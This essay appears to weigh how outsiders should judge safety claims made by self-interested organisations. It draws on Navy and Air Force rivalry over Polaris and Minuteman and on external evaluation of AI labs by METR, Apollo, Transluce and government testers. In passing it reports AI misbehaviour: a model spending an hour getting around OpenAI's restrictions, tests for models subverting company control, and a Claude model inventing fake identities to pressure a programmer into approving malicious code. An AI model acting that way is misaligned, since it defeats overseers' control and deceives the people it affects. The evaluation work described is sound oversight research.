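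Leading AI researchers disagree about open weights. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and he thinks it reckless to publish the weights of large models. Bengio, who stayed at a university, has similar worries about the most capable models. LeCun ran AI research at Meta and argued for openness there. He left around the end of 2025, after Meta had begun to turn towards closed models, and continued to argue for openness. Selection, in which a lab attracts people who already share its views, therefore explains his years at Meta better than advocacy, in which people defend their employer's interests.

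## How should outsiders judge a safety argument that suits the organisation making it?

Yann LeCun argued for open weights both while he worked at Meta and after he left. His career may help explain why he holds the view, but it can't show whether open weights are safer. It is a genetic fallacy to reject a claim only because of where it came from.

Admiral Burke made a claim about Polaris that suited the Navy very well and was broadly true. In July 1961, two days before he retired, he told a Senate committee that Polaris "could not be detected" and that he knew of no promising research into detecting it. Burr cites an Air Force record of the hearing, written by people who plainly disliked the testimony. In *The End of Overkill?*, Friedman, Preble and Fay (2013) judged that no adversary could destroy all of America's missile submarines. Their judgement strictly supports only the more careful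 claim Burke had made to his own admirals, that an enemy might sink any one boat but not the whole fleet at once.

The senators had to take Burke's word, because the research behind his answer was secret and much of it was the Navy's own. But anyone could check the Navy's reasoning that the first ten weapons to arrive would do far more damage than the next ten. A speaker's self-interest matters a good deal, but only when listeners can't check the argument step by step and have to take something on trust.

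Most safety arguments combine premises that outsiders can check with premises they have to take on trust. Outsiders can work out whether a limited trial would find most rare faults in a model, but not how much misuse OpenAI's monitors miss, because only OpenAI has the records. A sensible first step is to find the premises that rest on the organisation's word and reserve suspicion for those.

### How far should a convenient claim move a belief?

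Suppose an outsider thinks a lab's new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and the lab then announces that it is safe. The numbers here are only illustrative. If the lab would say this 95 percent of the time when it was true and 80 percent of the time when it was false, Bayes's rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives

P(safe, given the claim) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

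The announcement has barely changed anything. Now suppose the outsider is equally unsure whether the lab's safeguards have a serious gap, and the lab admits that they do. Such an admission is costly, so the lab might make it 60 percent of the time when it was true and only 10 percent of the time when it was false:

P(gap, given the admission) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86%

How far a statement should move a belief depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is about 1.2 for the announcement and 6 for the admission. It would take eleven independent announcements to move a belief as far as one admission, and statements from eleven people at the same lab are far from independent.

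An outsider can also learn from a lab's silence. In the first example, if the lab had not called its model safe, the outsider's belief would have fallen to 20 percent, a much bigger change than the announcement caused. Knowing which reassurances a company usually gives therefore helps an outsider notice when one is missing.

An admission deserves this much weight only if it works against the interests of the organisation making it. When a lab admits that AI is speeding up its own research, it concedes a danger but also tells investors that it owns a valuable technology. If the lab might say this 40 percent of the time when the claim was false, the admission would raise an outsider's belief in the claim only to 60 percent.

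Nobody knows the true percentages for any lab, but a lab's past behaviour gives some idea of them. An outsider who noticed how far the Navy's 1961 cost study favoured Polaris would have had good reason to discount the same office's next study, even before finding a mistake in it.

### What the services said about each other's missiles

A rival has the expertise to find mistakes and a reason to look for them. In the spring of 1958 the Secretary of Defense let each service comment on the others' programmes, and Burke described the results to his admirals in April. According to Burr, the Army and the Air Force both attacked Polaris. Burke complained about the Air Force's "drastic claims" of how cheaply and quickly it could build Minuteman. He thought the Air Force meant to use Minuteman to kill the Polaris programme.

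| Criticism in 1958 | Who made it | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had proved that Polaris would work | Army | True then, but the first boat was on patrol by the end of 1960 |
| Polaris was too inaccurate to hit specific targets | Army and Air Force | Right about silos, wrong about cities |
| Submarines might not stay on alert at their stations | Air Force | Boats on patrol did, but in 1969 only about half were on patrol |
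| Submarines might not be able to communicate under water | Air Force | Partly right |
| Minuteman would cost more than the Air Force said | Burke | Probably right |
| Minuteman would take longer than the Air Force said | Burke | Less convincing |

Polaris was more accurate than the Navy's planners had expected. By April 1960, four fully guided test flights had missed by an average of less than half a nautical mile, though that was still too far for the warhead to destroy a hardened silo reliably.

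A submerged submarine could receive low-frequency radio through an antenna trailed near the surface, but transmitting risked giving away its position. An attack could also destroy the transmitters on shore. During the 1960s the Navy began flying aircraft that could relay the president's orders if those transmitters were destroyed, so the communications problem was real and took years to fix.

The Air Force's estimate of Minuteman's cost later rose sharply, which supports Burke, though the report of that increase comes from the Navy. His doubts about the schedule look weaker. The Air Force put its first Minuteman missiles on alert in October 1962, four and a half years after he wrote, which was quick for a new long-range missile.

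The critics of Polaris nearly always asked the right questions, but they exaggerated how much the answers mattered. Even together, their objections were no reason to cancel it. An outsider should therefore use a rival's criticisms as a list of things to check and judge separately how serious they are. The criticism also pushed the Navy to produce evidence. In April 1960 Burke was still sending his admirals facts to answer the critics on accuracy, warhead power, communications and the submarines' vulnerability.

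### Did the rivalry do more good than harm?

Friedman and colleagues argue that the rivalry between the services, which Eisenhower said he hated, gave the country better ideas. Polaris led the Navy to finite deterrence, while the Army proposed "flexible response", which relied more on conventional troops. The Air Force's leaders opposed limited nuclear attacks until 1960 because they thought restraint would hand the initiative to the enemy. In this account, they began to promote sparing cities once Polaris threatened their mission. Civilian leaders could then choose among several strategies instead of the one the Air Force alone would have offered.

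The case against rivalry between the services is that the country paid for every competitor's weapon. The United States ended up with a triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarine missiles, and Friedman and colleagues argue that the services justified having all three only afterwards. They estimated in 2013 that a smaller force carried entirely by submarines would save about $20 billion a year. Their employer, the Cato Institute, favours a smaller military, so this conclusion suits it.

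But their remedy, more competition, is less predictable. They think the worst period for debate began in the 1960s, when the Navy and the Air Force stopped attacking each other's weapons and started arguing that the country needed the whole triad. After that, nobody with inside knowledge had much reason to point out weak arguments.

Agreement between rivals is poor evidence when they all gain from what they agree on. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have clauses that let some safeguards depend on what competitors do, and the fact that all three have them adds little to the clauses' credibility.

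Rivalry may also get too much credit for new ideas. *The Politics of Naval Innovation* (Hayes and Smith, 1994) compares three explanations of military innovation. Barry Posen credits civilians who intervene, Stephen Rosen credits senior officers, and Vincent Davis credits persistent officers in the middle ranks. The book tests these theories on two later naval weapons and finds that none explains them best. Polaris partly supports all three, since an outside panel suggested putting a missile on ships, Burke forced the programme through, and junior researchers found the fuel that made it practical.

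The case that rivals supply information is stronger. Hayes and Smith draw on work by Jeffrey Sands, who found that organisations are bad at evaluating themselves and that their leaders rarely hear arguments that challenge their assumptions. A rival will make those arguments without being asked.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a friendlier version of this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off, and both published their results that August.

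Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful projects, but that o3, OpenAI's model for harder reasoning, behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that Claude was good at obeying a developer's rules when a user tried to override them, but easier than o3 to trick in some other ways. Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of difficult factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

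Each company published some results that favoured its competitor. These are the most believable results, because a lab that used the exercise only for advertising would have left them out.

The tests were narrower than the services' quarrel in 1958. The Army and the Air Force had attacked the Navy's plans, and Burke had attacked the Air Force's prices and dates. The labs tested models that anyone could already use, and neither asked whether the other should have released them. The exercise therefore couldn't settle the dispute between iterative deployment and responsible scaling. The results were also partly out of date when they were published, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month.

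A single outside assessor can avoid some of these problems. In early 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw chains of thought. It assessed all four companies in one exercise, and no lab could choose only the questions its own models would answer well. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

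### Who could order an answer?

The Navy and Air Force shared a source of funding and both answered to the Secretary of Defense. He could make them comment on each other's weapons, order a study such as WSEG-50 from people outside the dispute, and cut a programme, as McNamara did. The Navy's proposal to withhold Minuteman funding until the Air Force supplied its data made sense because the same department controlled both the funding and access to the data.

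A common superior can still make the wrong decision. In September 1959 Burke warned the Joint Chiefs that if a service overestimated the effort an attack required, the country would have a "needlessly high number of weapons". He wanted the Chiefs to take back control of war planning. Eisenhower instead let SAC's commander direct it, and the target list grew much as Burke had feared. SAC had set the standard despite having a large stake in the answer. AI labs are in a similar position when they write their own thresholds for dangerous capability.

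No one has the kind of authority over the labs that the Secretary had over the services. The labs' money comes from investors and customers, who can withdraw it but have reason to ask mainly about risks to themselves. Several governments have some authority over the labs, but each sees only part of the industry. Maurice Stans, the President's budget director, got a poor answer when he asked why the country needed other weapons besides Polaris, but his position allowed him to ask again. No one has comparable standing to ask the labs why the world needs another frontier model.

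Daily use of their models gives the labs evidence that the services never had, but a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence of how likely one is. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a reckless way of releasing AI carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a careful way carries 1 percent. After one year without a catastrophe, someone who started from even odds should be only 51 percent confident that the labs are being careful, and after ten such years, about 60 percent.

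### METR inside Anthropic

The labs have no common superior, but they have begun to invite outside assessors in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. The break-in at Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still developing, so a test just before release would have come too late. Apollo sells this kind of expertise, but the order of events supports its argument.

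On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had employee-like access to the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, redact non-public information.

On 5 November, METR published its first large report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind the report, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, but it was unsure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused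 about 80 percent of the acceleration.

A second METR report shows what an outsider can gain from this access. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling would cross one of the company's own thresholds. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public statement with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic said its estimate was probably too high but also called it "plausible" that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold.

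This small numerical difference changes the meaning a great deal, and the public version was the one that suited Anthropic. No outsider could have found the difference from the public report. In Anthropic's favour, the company itself gave METR the private version.

The redactions are a more serious weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. That is a fair safety reason and also a commercial one, and only someone who has read the missing passages could tell which mattered more.

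Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. That check would have provided some of the best available evidence on COST, because computing power is the scarcest thing a lab can give up.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, an answer McNamara would not have accepted from the Air Force. White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

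Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash from the labs but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

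METR's later findings partly rebut the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, since a captured reviewer would not have reported that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. METR has also had some influence, as it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February risk report after METR reviewed part of it (METR, 2026). But the concerns about staffing and authority remain, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

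### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations working to narrower terms. This is how they compare with METR's arrangement at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, data and staff, much as an employee would | Its conclusions, without what Anthropic redacts |
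| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Its findings, subject to redactions |
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | Findings about released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | General lessons, though its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

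None of them can stop a training run or a release, though Transluce comes closest to reporting to someone who can. Under the pilot described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which OpenAI announced in 2024 could delay a release. Transluce can also raise complaints about access with the committee.

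The ban on publishing results about internal models leaves a large gap. The model that spent an hour getting around OpenAI's restrictions in 2026 was used only internally. If Transluce had found that behaviour, these terms would have stopped it from telling the public. Transluce acknowledges such limits and writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. That right is valuable because a refusal should lower an outsider's confidence. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)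 reports that the limits may still prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. An assessor who mainly helps a company fix its models may make them safer, but gives outsiders little basis for judging the company.

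How evaluators should be paid is also unsettled. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture has the staff that METR lacks, but it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to find that AI is safe to adopt. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

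### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation don't depend on the labs for income. But they are testing bodies rather than regulators, and they rely largely on a company's cooperation to see a model before its release. They can still find serious faults. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of the British institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code, and Anthropic acknowledged it publicly.

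Outsiders can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, as the American center did with DeepSeek's. Anyone who doubts Meta's account of Muse Spark Open can download the model and check, but they can't do the same for Muse Wonder or see how Meta decided which of the two to publish.

A government can stop a release, though its testers cannot. The Trump administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. But it was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, and a company that expects its government to use test results against it has less reason to let the testers in. By contrast, Eisenhower's admirals could not refuse to show the Secretary of Defense their missile, even though they distrusted the Air Force.
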